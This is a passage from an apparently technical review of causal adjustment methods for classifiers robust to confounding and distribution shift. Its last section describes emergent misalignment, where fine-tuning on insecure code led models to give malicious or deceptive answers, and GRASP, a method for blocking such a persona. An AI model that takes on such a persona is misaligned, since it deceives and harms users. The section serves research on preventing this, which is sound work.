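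With thousands of overlapping words, the regression could still spread part of gender's influence over the words that signal it. What prevents this is the regularisation penalty, which grows with the square of each coefficient. Landeiro and Culotta encode z as two inputs. One equals v for men and 0 for women, and the other is the reverse. As a simplified case, take a word that every woman uses and no man does, and suppose the model needs a difference of s between women's and men's scores. The penalty is smallest when the word's coefficient is

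s / (1 + 2v²).

The word accounts for a third of the difference when v = 1 but only 0.5% when v = 10, because the z inputs can then account for it with much smaller coefficients. A word like "brooklyn" keeps its weight because it indicates the city among both men and women, so z cannot replace it.

In training data where 90 per cent of the New Yorkers were men, setting v to 10 moved the coefficients for "makeup", "bestie" and other gendered words close to zero, while those for "brooklyn" and "dodgers" shrank only slightly.

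The averaging step cannot change the order of the documents. The regression adds the contributions of the words and of z, and the averaging uses the same weights p(z) for every new document, so a document with a higher word score always gets a higher probability. Any improvement in the ranking comes from the training step.

The additive form also hides failures of positivity. If a phrase occurs only in women's tweets, there are no data on what it would indicate in a man's tweet, but the model applies the same coefficient to both.

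Landeiro and Culotta aim only to make predictions more robust. They make no causal claim, and remark that it would be strange to say that using a word causes someone to belong to a class.

### When the link between confounder and label changes

The Twitter data covered 6,000 users, divided evenly by gender and city. Landeiro and Culotta drew training and test sets from these users, varying the share of men who lived in New York between 10 and 90 per cent while keeping the overall shares of each gender and city fixed. When the correlation between gender and city differed by at least 0.6 between training and test, adjustment with v = 10 was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the correlation stayed the same, it was at most about 2 points less accurate.

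A simpler remedy, subsampling, discards training cases until all four combinations of label and confounder are equally common. On the Twitter data, it did about as well as adjustment under the largest shifts. On film reviews, where the label was sentiment and the confounder was whether the film was horror, it was about ten points less accurate than the other methods. Only 5 per cent of the positive reviews concerned horror films, so balancing the four groups left little training data.

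Speeches from the Canadian parliament were a harder test. The label was the speaker's party, Liberal or Conservative, and the confounder was whether that party was in government. The Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. Party and government status therefore coincide within the earlier parliament, so no regression on those speeches can separate how Liberals speak from how governing parties speak. Subsampling led the other methods by 5 to 15 points when five examples from the later parliament were added to the training data, but backdoor adjustment overtook it once there were 58.

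Shifts of this kind also occur gradually. In their later paper, Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of US Congress members from tweets, with the topic (healthcare or not) as the confounder. They trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from the following years. As the correlation between topic and party changed by up to 0.4, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of ordinary regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64. At the largest shift, the adjusted model scored about 8 points higher than ordinary regression.

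Adjustment can also do slight harm. On Yelp reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender made sentiment predictions a little worse when the link between gender and sentiment changed. A classifier could barely infer gender from these reviews, so δ₁ was small and there was little bias to remove. Landeiro and Culotta suggest that the extra inputs led the model to overfit.

The confounder must also be recorded accurately. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) deliberately mislabelled the gender of 20 per cent of the training users. The adjusted model lost much of its stability, with the standard deviation of its F1 scores rising from 0.028 to 0.062.

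### Clinical notes from two institutions

Medical datasets often combine notes from several hospitals, which differ in how staff write and in how common a condition is among the selected patients. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with 4,405 social-history sections from patient records. Of the sections from the University of Washington (UW), which concerned patients with chronic pain, 41.1 per cent documented drug abuse, compared with 19.8 per cent of those from MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records. The gap probably reflects how each site selected its notes, but a classifier may still learn that UW's writing style indicates drug abuse.

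The experiment varied the link between source and label through the ratio

α = P(drug abuse | MIMIC) / P(drug abuse | UW).

In training, the two rates were 0.2 and 0.5, so α was 0.4. In the test sets, α ranged from 0 to 10 as far as the data allowed, while the overall share of positive notes and the share of notes from each source stayed the same as in training. Excluding impossible combinations left 1,287 settings, and Ding and colleagues repeated each five times. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if a model ranks every positive note above every negative one.

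When the inputs recorded only which words occurred, the adjusted model scored between 0.90 and 0.94, a narrower range than ordinary logistic regression's 0.87 to 0.95. The adjusted model eventually scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than logistic regression when the test sets contained relatively more positive notes from MIMIC than the training set did, but 0.01 to 0.02 lower when they contained relatively more from UW.

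The pattern was the same when Sentence-BERT, a small neural language model, converted each note into a vector of 384 numbers. Adjustment scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the baseline at the largest shifts towards MIMIC and 0.01 to 0.02 lower in the other direction. Ding and colleagues conclude that the method beats the baseline only when the shift is towards the minority source, which has fewer positive notes in training.

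The design explains this asymmetry. An unadjusted model treats UW's style as a sign of drug abuse. If α falls below 0.4, positive notes are even more concentrated at UW than in training, so relying on style helps the model more. As α rises above 0.4, relying on style helps less, and above 1 it makes predictions worse. If this explanation is right, reversing the link between UW and positive notes in training should reverse the pattern.

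It did so in a second study, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). Training with α = 3 produced roughly a mirror image of the results for α = 0.33.

That study also added vectors from Llama 2, a much larger language model, and a hate-speech task with two sources. For each method, Ding and colleagues fitted a line relating AUPRC to log α in the test set. A slope of zero means the shift had no overall effect. The table gives slopes after training with α = 0.33, when 48 per cent of the clinical notes and 44 per cent of the hate-speech texts were positive.

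| Text representation | Drug abuse, unadjusted | Drug abuse, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words present | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Adjustment flattened every line. Pre-training alone offered little protection, since the unadjusted Llama 2 models were about as sensitive as the word-based model, and the largest was no steadier than the smallest. On hate speech, adjustment worked less well for the neural representations, possibly because the word-based model gives each source-specific word its own coefficient, whereas a neural vector mixes the source with everything else. The word-based model had the flattest line on that task, but its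 AUPRC was lower than that of the neural representations, and adjustment lowered it further.

### A benchmark for provenance shift

In these studies the networks stayed frozen and only a regression on top of them learned the task. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, fine-tuned the language model BERT itself. They define provenance shift as a change in P(Y | Z) between training and use, where Z is the source of the data and the causal graph X ← Z → Y stays the same. Their measure is

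log α = log [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)],

in base 10. They train at −0.6 and test at values from −1 to 1, treating +0.6 as the main out-of-distribution test. Since both labels and both sources are equally common, −0.6 means that about 20 per cent of cases from one source and 80 per cent from the other are positive. At +0.6 the two sources trade places.

The toolkit contains nineteen algorithms and six tasks from five datasets. In three tasks Z is the source of the data, such as the hospital, and in the other three it is an attribute, such as the patient's sex. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test cases where the model is least accurate.

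Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of their main comparison because it is not meant for networks trained end to end and did worse than the other methods. They report its scores separately for five tasks. The table compares these scores with those for ordinary training and two kinds of resampling, all in per cent at log α = +0.6.

| Task and confounder | Ordinary training | Backdoor adjustment | Upsampling | Downsampling |
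|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, by hospital | 83 | 52 | 87 | 87 |
| Hate speech, by source | 51 | 53 | 58 | 61 |
| Death in hospital, by sex | 28 | 39 | 46 | 51 |
| Textual entailment, by genre | 36 | 33 | 56 | 63 |
| Toxic comments, by mention of Black people | 51 | 38 | 67 | 72 |

Backdoor adjustment clearly beat ordinary training on one task and beat it by a negligible margin on another. It did worse than ordinary training on the other three, and worse than both kinds of resampling on all five. The comparison is slightly unfair because backdoor adjustment used default settings, while the other results come from tuned models. But ordinary training with default settings and slightly different batches scored 85 per cent on the drug abuse task, so the lack of tuning is unlikely to explain backdoor adjustment's score of 52.

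The drug-abuse notes are the same collection on which adjustment had given steady results in 2023. A likely reason for the difference is the penalty that shifts weight from words to z in logistic regression. The toolkit sets BERT's equivalent, weight decay, to zero by default, so BERT can keep inferring the source from the text without penalty. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. When there are too few cases for subsampling, Tan and colleagues still recommend backdoor adjustment for classifiers that are sensitive to the source. The evidence supports that advice for regressions on fixed features, but not for a fine-tuned network.

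Resampling removes the correlation from the training data instead. Suppose each hospital supplies 500 notes, with 80 per cent positive at one and 20 per cent at the other. The four combinations of hospital and label contain 400, 100, 100 and 400 notes. Downsampling keeps 100 of each, and upsampling repeats notes from the smaller combinations until each has 400. In both cases the hospital no longer predicts the label, so learning to recognise the hospital does not help the network fit the training data.

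Ordinary training averaged 57 per cent over the three tasks with genuine sources, compared with 64 for upsampling and 65 for downsampling. Most of the more elaborate algorithms scored between 56 and 60. The best of them, LISA, which also balances the data as it blends training examples, reached 62. Tan and colleagues conclude that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. They warn that this becomes difficult when the confounder has hundreds of categories, because the rarest category limits how much data can be kept.

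All of these comparisons depend on a record of Z for the training cases. Tan and colleagues call identifying a shift in P(Y | Z) "mathematically intractable" if the confounder is entirely hidden and has no proxy. Chen and colleagues have no such record of the incomplete semantic factor.

### Stability and accuracy

Tan and colleagues derive an exact condition for stability. If a classifier's output is independent of the source given the true label, and the overall share of each label stays the same, its expected error does not change with P(Y | Z). For example, if a model detects 80 per cent of positive notes at both hospitals and correctly rejects 90 per cent of negative ones at both, moving positive notes from one hospital to the other leaves its accuracy unchanged. A model that gives every note the same answer also satisfies the condition, so stability does not guarantee accurate predictions.

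An invented example shows what stability can cost. Suppose 60 per cent of notes state plainly whether the patient uses drugs, and the rest reveal only which hospital they came from. In training, 80 per cent of notes from hospital A and 20 per cent from hospital B are positive, among clear and unclear notes alike. One classifier uses the hospital to decide the unclear notes. The other ignores it and is right about half of them. Their accuracies, in per cent, depend on the test data:

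| | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the hospital | 92 | 80 | 68 |
| Ignores the hospital | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The second classifier's accuracy is stable, but it is more accurate than the first only when the link reverses. If the link holds three times out of four and reverses otherwise, the first averages 86 per cent, against 80 for the second. A developer might still prefer the second to avoid the risk of 68 per cent accuracy, but that choice depends on their attitude to risk, which can't be derived from a causal graph.

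Landeiro and Culotta build this choice into their method. To set the adjustment strength v, they simulate many shifts within the training data and choose the value that maximises

mean(F1) − (1/λ) · standard deviation(F1).

Raising λ gives more weight to the average score and less to stability. On the Twitter data, a λ near zero selected v = 50, λ = 1 selected v = 10, and a high enough λ selected v = 5.

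*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) also notes that methods that discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy on data like the training data. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports that predictors restricted to invariant relationships often do worse than ordinarily trained ones on new data too, when some causes of the outcome are unobserved and the association they discard still holds after the shift.

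Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that strict invariance can even discard information that is useful everywhere. For example, staff at only one hospital might use a certain abbreviation for injected drugs. The abbreviation identifies drug use wherever it appears, but a predictor whose output must not change with the hospital has to ignore it. With backdoor adjustment, the regression can keep the abbreviation's coefficient, because the abbreviation still predicts the label among notes from that hospital.

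Adjusting for a recorded confounder slightly reduces performance when the old association still holds and improves it when the association changes. Chen and colleagues' average of three foundation models instead gained accuracy on balanced test sets, where only the class frequencies are assumed to differ from training. That gain is more consistent with an effect of ensembling than with the removal of a useful association.

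## Front-door adjustment when the confounder is hidden

Backdoor adjustment needs a record of the confounder or a stand-in for it, such as the three foundation models that Chen and colleagues average. Front-door adjustment instead uses a mediator M, a variable that carries the effect of X to Y. Pearl introduced the method in 1995 with the example of smoking (X), lung cancer (Y) and tar in the lungs (M). A hidden genotype U might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer, so comparing smokers with non-smokers could mislead. Measuring tar solves the problem if smoking causes cancer only through tar and the genotype affects tar only through smoking.

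### The criterion and its formula

M satisfies the front-door criterion under three conditions:

1. Every path of forward arrows from X to Y passes through M.
2. There is no open backdoor path from X to M.
3. X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The formula comes from applying backdoor adjustment twice. Between X and M there is nothing to adjust for, so

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).

Between M and Y there is one backdoor path, M ← X ← U → Y, and holding X fixed blocks it:

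P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

Setting X to x produces each value m with probability P(m | x), and each m then has its own effect on Y. Chaining the two steps gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

U has disappeared from the formula. The x′ in the inner sum runs over all values of X, whatever value the intervention sets.

An invented example can check this, because its author knows the hidden variable. Let U = 1 in half of all cases. X = 1 has probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0, and M = 1 has probability 0.8 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.1 + 0.2M + 0.6U. An analyst who can't see U would expect these counts of Y = 1 in 1,000 cases:

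| | M = 1 | M = 0 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 336 of 400 (0.84) | 64 of 100 (0.64) | 400 of 500 (0.80) |
| X = 0 | 36 of 100 (0.36) | 64 of 400 (0.16) | 100 of 500 (0.20) |

The raw gap between X = 1 and X = 0 is 0.60. For the effect of M, the analyst averages each column with equal weights, since X = 1 in half the cases:

P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.60

P(Y = 1 | do(M = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40

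Weighting these by how often each M follows from X gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.44

The true values agree. Setting X = 1 leaves U = 1 in half the cases, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.56.

### Where the criterion fails

Suppose X also raises the probability of Y by 0.10 without going through M. The true gap grows from 0.12 to 0.22, but the front-door formula still gives 0.12. The table can't reveal the mistake, because a different hidden confounder could produce the same counts. In the smoking example, any route from smoking to cancer other than tar would cause the same kind of error. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that researchers have rarely applied the criterion and suggests its demanding requirements may be why.

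The formula also needs a version of positivity, which requires every value of M to occur with every value of X. If M always equalled X in the table, the cells for X = 1, M = 0 and X = 0, M = 1 would be empty, and we could not compute the inner sum.

This is a serious problem for neural networks, where the mediator M is usually a set of features that the network computes from its input. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) argues that such features satisfy the second condition because no confounder can change them once the image is known. But this also means that each image occurs with only one value of M. The formula requires P(y | x′, m) with the features of one image and the pixels of another, a combination that never occurs. As with backdoor adjustment, the network's estimate for such a combination is an extrapolation.

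### Causal Fine-Tuning and the Amazon example

The most developed application to fine-tuning is a method for language models in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. If 80 per cent of the Amazon reviews are positive and 80 per cent of the Yelp reviews are negative, the combined data look balanced, but the model can learn to treat signs of Amazon as signs of a positive review. It will then do badly if Amazon reviews later become mostly negative.

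An ordinary word such as "long" can also be the spurious cue. An earlier poster, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, gives examples where Amazon customers praise a long battery life and Yelp customers complain of a long wait. When the pattern reverses, Amazon customers complain of a long start-up and Yelp customers praise a long menu.

Yu and colleagues consider a hidden confounder U. They assume that P(y | x, u) stays the same in a new setting, while P(u | x) may change in any way. Because the new link between U and the text is unknown, they assume by default that there is none, so they predict with P(y | do(x)). They acknowledge that the text and labels alone cannot identify this quantity, so they need further assumptions about what the text contains.

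#### The split into stable and shift-sensitive features

The method describes each text by three vectors. R₀ is its representation in the original, frozen language model, R₁ is its representation in the fine-tuned model, and Φ is a summary of low-level features. The stable, high-level component M is what R₀ and R₁ have in common. The main assumptions are:

- Apart from M, the two representations contain only unrelated nuisance factors.
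- A change of setting affects only the nuisance factor in R₁, so M keeps its relationship with the label.
- Φ affects the label only through M. A hidden factor may influence both Φ and the label, but none may directly influence both M and the label.

An existing theorem about learning from two views of the same data then allows M to be recovered if the representations lose no information about the underlying factors.

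Under these assumptions, setting the text to x fixes M at m(x), and only M affects the label. The one open backdoor path from M to the label runs through Φ, so the method adjusts for Φ:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_x′ P(y | Φ(x′), m(x)) P(x′).

The classifier keeps a review's stable component, combines it with the low-level features of other reviews, and averages the predictions. This is the inner sum of the front-door formula, with Φ in place of X. The outer sum reduces to a single term because each text has only one value of M.

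#### Changes to BERT

Yu and colleagues start with two copies of BERT, freeze one and fine-tune the other. A small network maps both representations to M, which has a quarter as many dimensions as BERT's own vectors. It learns by minimising

‖p(m | r₀) − p(m | r₁)‖² − H(p(m | r₀)) − H(p(m | r₁)),

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term makes the two copies agree about M. The entropy terms prevent the network from achieving agreement by giving every text the same M.

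Φ comes from BERT's embedding layer, which represents words before the model has combined them into sentences. The method divides the text into ten stretches, averages the word vectors in each, then averages the ten results and passes the result through another small network. During training, it shuffles the Φ vectors among the texts in a batch and trains the classifier on each text's M and reassigned Φ. At test time, the method no longer needs the frozen copy. It repeats the shuffling 20 times and averages the predictions, so the result for one review depends slightly on the other reviews in the batch.

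#### Results at different strengths of correlation

Yu and colleagues introduced the spurious correlation themselves so that they could control it. In one experiment they added strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" to the reviews, so that the string matched the label in 90 per cent of training cases. They lowered this share in steps to 10 per cent across the test sets. Each model had 5,000 texts per class, with a fifth of them held back for validation. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs.

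| Share of test cases where the string matches the label | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.39 | 78.05 | 64.75 | 51.36 | 37.78 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 91.34 | 76.59 | 61.77 | 46.96 | 31.83 |
| Average of weights along one training run (SWA) | 91.26 | 80.34 | 69.63 | 58.59 | 47.41 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.59 | 80.32 | 70.08 | 59.68 | 49.22 |
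| M only | 91.07 | 78.93 | 66.80 | 54.62 | 42.25 |
| Φ only | 89.81 | 70.49 | 51.24 | 32.03 | 12.60 |

Causal Fine-Tuning scores 0.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning when the correlation stays the same and 11.4 points above it when the correlation reverses. It beats SWA, which involves no causal reasoning, by at most 1.8 points. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods at 70 or 50 per cent (p = 0.97 and 0.62), and they did not report tests for the larger shifts.

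The other experiment attached meaningless endings to "the" and "and". SWA outperformed Causal Fine-Tuning at every shifted level. At 10 per cent, it scored 62.92 on Yelp and 59.75 on Amazon, against 58.40 and 56.40 for Causal Fine-Tuning and about 49 for ordinary fine-tuning. When Yu and colleagues made the planted signal four times as strong on Amazon, Causal Fine-Tuning scored higher than SWA, with 42.42 to 41.15 at 10 per cent. At eight times the strength, the scores were 33.11 and 33.05. Causal Fine-Tuning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank with more data and became insignificant at about 7,000 texts per class.

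All the models still rely heavily on the planted string. Because the classes are balanced, F1 is close to accuracy, so the scores at 90 and 10 per cent give an estimate of how often each model is right when the string contradicts the label. Ordinary fine-tuning is right about 31 per cent of the time, SWA 42 and Causal Fine-Tuning 44, all below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

#### Whether the learned features fit the assumptions

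The results also test the causal graph. If M were the stable component, a classifier that used only M would score the same in every column, because changing the setting would affect neither M nor its link with the label. Instead, its score falls from 91 to 42. The graph also implies that the link between Φ and the label should be stable, because no arrow leads from the setting to Φ, but the classifier that used only Φ was the least stable of all.

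Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They designed the planted correlations to violate the idealised graph, and they describe the learned M as a proxy, "not as a recovered ground-truth causal variable". They treat the graph as a guide for designing the training procedure, and its value depends on the resulting scores.

The training procedure also appears to depart from the formula, which requires estimating P(y | Φ, m) from texts with their own Φ and then averaging over other texts' Φ. The published algorithm shuffles Φ before the classifier learns, so the borrowed Φ gives no information about the label beyond what M already provides, and the classifier can at best learn P(y | m). In the invented table, P(Y = 1 | M = 1) is 372/500, or 0.74, whereas adjustment gives 0.60. Training on matching pairs and shuffling only at test time would be closer to the formula, but Yu and colleagues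 don't report a version that does this.

Their ablations do show that the frozen model matters. When they replaced it with a second view from the fine-tuned model, the score at 10 per cent fell from 49.22 to 37.24, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The shuffling also seems to help, since M alone scored only 42.25. If the classifier learns to ignore the borrowed Φ, the shuffled features may work as noise that discourages overfitting. Replacing them with random vectors would test this. The features don't have to be low-level, since taking Φ from BERT's last layer still gave 46.80 in a comparison over three runs.

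### Task-irrelevant knowledge in CLIP

Zhang, Li and colleagues had already applied front-door adjustment to CLIP in 2024, in *Rethinking Misalignment in Vision-Language Model Adaptation from a Causal Perspective*. They studied prompts that a developer trains on some classes and then uses for new ones. When these prompts are tuned for too long, they get better on the training classes and worse on the new ones. The researchers attribute this to knowledge in CLIP that is irrelevant to the new task, and they treat that knowledge as a common cause of the image and the prediction.

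They chose front-door adjustment because nobody can observe this knowledge or separate it cleanly from the relevant kind, so they could not adjust for it directly. *CausalFSFG* (2025), a method for telling similar categories apart from a few examples, gives the same reason. Jiangmeng Li, a co-author of the CLIP paper, later joined Chen and colleagues in using backdoor adjustment instead.

CDC, the CLIP method, uses the task-relevant meaning of an image, such as a pet's coat colour or ear shape, as the mediator. CDC learns several prompt templates and uses an extra loss to make them represent different attributes. It then combines their predictions, giving less weight to uncertain ones.

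To make the formula computable, Zhang and colleagues replace P(y | x′, s) with P(y | s), where s is the mediator. The formula becomes Σ_s P(s | x) P(y | s), which no longer averages over other images and so no longer adjusts for the confounder. With the numbers in the invented table, it gives 0.65 for X = 1 and 0.35 for X = 0, a gap of 0.29 instead of the correct 0.12.

Across 11 datasets, CDC raised accuracy on new classes from 75.14 to 77.38 per cent and the harmonic mean of accuracy on old and new classes from 78.55 to 80.25. Averaging the predictions of four templates, without the other components, raised the harmonic mean to 79.36, so ordinary ensembling accounts for almost half of that gain.

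### Bridge and object detection

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge*, apply the formula to detectors that train in one setting and must work in others. In one example, a detector built on frozen DINOv2 and trained on about 3,000 street scenes mistook a bicycle near a pedestrian for a rider, because bicycles and people often appear together. Hong and colleagues treat such co-occurrence, along with lighting and style, as hidden confounders.

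Their mediator is the output of a small convolutional layer applied to the frozen features. They move the averages in the front-door formula inside the classifier with the geometric-mean shortcut, which leaves two quantities to estimate: the average feature vector over all images and the expected mediator for the current image. For both, Bridge projects features onto a small set of K learned directions, the rows of a matrix B:

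estimate = X_q Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B,

where X_q is the current image's features after reweighting. The final representation adds the two estimates to the mediator itself.

The table shows mean average precision on five benchmarks. The last column gives results for an earlier front-door method, based on cross-attention, that Hong and colleagues added to the same DINOv3 detector.

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with Bridge | DINOv3 | DINOv3 with Bridge | DINOv3 with earlier method |
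|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cameras | 51.8 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Fog | 52.8 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| Artworks | 65.4 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Bad weather and night | 40.8 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 48.2 |
| Drone images in fog and darkness | 42.2 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 46.8 |

Bridge improves every result, by an average of 4.4 points for DINOv2 and 1.8 for the stronger DINOv3. The earlier method lowers three of the five scores, although it is described as implementing the same formula. The causal derivation therefore can't fully explain Bridge's gains.

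Compression is a more likely explanation for the gain. The average over all images should be the same for every input, but Bridge estimates it from the current image, producing a simplified version of that image's own features. In the fog test with DINOv3, projection onto the learned directions accounts for 3.2 of the 3.9 points gained, and the best setting kept one-eighth as many directions as the original features had. Discarding minor variation could well make a detector steadier in fog without blocking any path through a confounder. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method approximates the averages instead of deriving them.

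### Which assumption suits partial features

In all three methods, the network learns the mediator, and the mediator's validity is as much an assumption as the claim that CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are strata of a confounder. Front-door adjustment does not require listing the hidden factor's values, but it does require finding features that carry the whole effect of the input.

That requirement is hardest to meet when a model has captured only part of a class. Suppose the mediator consists of a network's features for a dog's head. The dog's body also affects which label is correct, and its influence bypasses the mediator, as the direct effect of 0.10 did in the numerical example. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (2022) states that its front-door estimate improves as the mediator captures more of the image's meaning. The method therefore works best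 with complete features, which such a model lacks. If Y is the model's own prediction, the model's features carry the whole effect, but there is no confounding to remove.

Front-door adjustment is more plausible when the features cover the class well and the hidden factor is a nuisance, as in the Amazon example. Readers can usually judge a review's sentiment from its wording without knowing which site it came from. Backdoor adjustment is more plausible when someone has recorded the nuisance and it varies among otherwise similar cases, as the hospital does in clinical notes. Neither set of conditions fits well when the features miss a dog's body.

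Training the weak features directly may be more effective. In *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, Yang, Huang and Wei combine this with front-door adjustment and report the effect of each. They found that a fine-tuned network could overlook a bird's neck, which helps tell similar species apart but had mattered little in pre-training. On 3.08 per cent of the bird test images, the fine-tuned network was wrong where a network trained from scratch was right.

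To address "rare features", the method selects nine patches of each image that currently do little to separate the correct class from the closest competing class. An extra loss makes matching patches more similar within a class and less similar between classes. For misleading features, the method treats the pre-training data as a confounder and uses front-door adjustment because that data is unavailable.

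Average accuracy on three datasets of birds, cars and aircraft was 85.1 per cent for the baseline, 87.8 with the front-door component, 88.8 with the rare-feature loss and 89.2 with both. Across all eight image datasets, adding the front-door component to the rare-feature loss raised average accuracy only from 89.91 to 89.99 per cent.

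## Blocking a confounded factor while fine-tuning a language model

Front-door methods for text look for features that carry the whole effect of the input. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a method that instead restricts how fine-tuning can change a language model's weights. GRASP is meant to block a trait that all or most of the training examples share, such as a malicious persona or a political slant, while still letting the model learn the task.

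### The curator's intent as a common cause

The main example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the finding that fine-tuning a model on code with undisclosed security flaws can make it give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, while training on secure code does not. After fine-tuning on the flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48.

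In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' causal graph, the curator's intent C influences both the task T (writing insecure code) and a trait S (the persona of someone hiding the flaws). Fine-tuning then builds both into the weights. They describe the model's answers as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

Suppose the malicious persona gives a harmful answer half the time. If its weight on an ordinary question is 0.001, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 0.08, the persona adds 4 percentage points. Because every training example comes from this persona, its weight rises even for questions unrelated to code.

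A control from the original study supports the graph. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), relabelling the code as a legitimate security exercise similarly reduced the share of misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from 4.75 per cent to zero. The contrast doesn't appear in every model, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

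This graph is more convincing than the one with the incomplete semantic factor, because a curator chooses both the task and the framing, and changing the framing is an experiment on the supposed cause. But the persona never varies within the insecure-code data, so it can't correlate with anything there. The correlation exists only in comparison with data from outside the dataset, where people also write insecure code by accident or for teaching. Backdoor adjustment on this dataset alone would also violate positivity, because it contains no insecure code without the persona.

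The training method also affects misalignment, so curation is not the whole cause. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. When they trained low-rank matrices (LoRA), 3.4 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they updated all the weights. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so strengthening an existing persona is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

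### Finding a direction and blocking it

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way and save the change ΔW to each weight matrix.
2. Find the largest singular value of each ΔW and its two unit vectors. The vector v is the input pattern to which the strongest part of the change responds, and u is the output pattern it produces.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the original weights. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

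An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the calculation. In the ordinary run, the persona changes the weight from input 1 to output 1 by 3, and the task changes the weight from input 2 to output 2 by 1. With rows separated by semicolons,

ΔW = [3, 0; 0, 1],

so u and v are both (1, 0). If a gradient in the new run is [2, 0.5; 0.4, 1], then uᵀgv = 2, and the projection leaves

[0, 0.5; 0.4, 1].

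Only the persona's entry disappears. But if the task had changed its weight by 4, u and v would both have been (0, 1), and GRASP would have blocked the task and kept the persona. The method always blocks the strongest part of the change, so it works only if that part is the unwanted trait.

With plain gradient descent, the projection keeps uᵀWv at its pre-trained value. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients, which could let some of the blocked change back in. They checked this in a small model trained on medical advice, where the blocked direction's share of the weight change, measured by length, averaged 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP.

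### The assumptions behind the identification

The theory treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients from N training examples. It splits each gradient into a trait part and a task part, g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T, and makes three assumptions:

- **The trait is coherent.** Its part is α_i u_S v_Sᵀ, which has the same direction in every example. Only the strength α_i varies, and it is always positive, with mean ᾱ.
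- **The task is complex.** Its part is μ_T + ξ_i, where μ_T is the average and ξ_i is independent noise of typical size at most τ. The average is spread about evenly over r_T directions, so no direction is stronger than ‖μ_T‖/√r_T, where ‖μ_T‖ is the total size.
- **The trait is surprising.** ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ_T‖ and τ/√N.

The last assumption relies on cross-entropy giving large gradients for outputs to which the model assigns low probability. A coding model can already write code, but it doesn't treat every program as the work of someone concealing flaws. Safety training should make a malicious persona even less likely.

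The identification theorem says that the top singular vectors then approximate the trait's direction:

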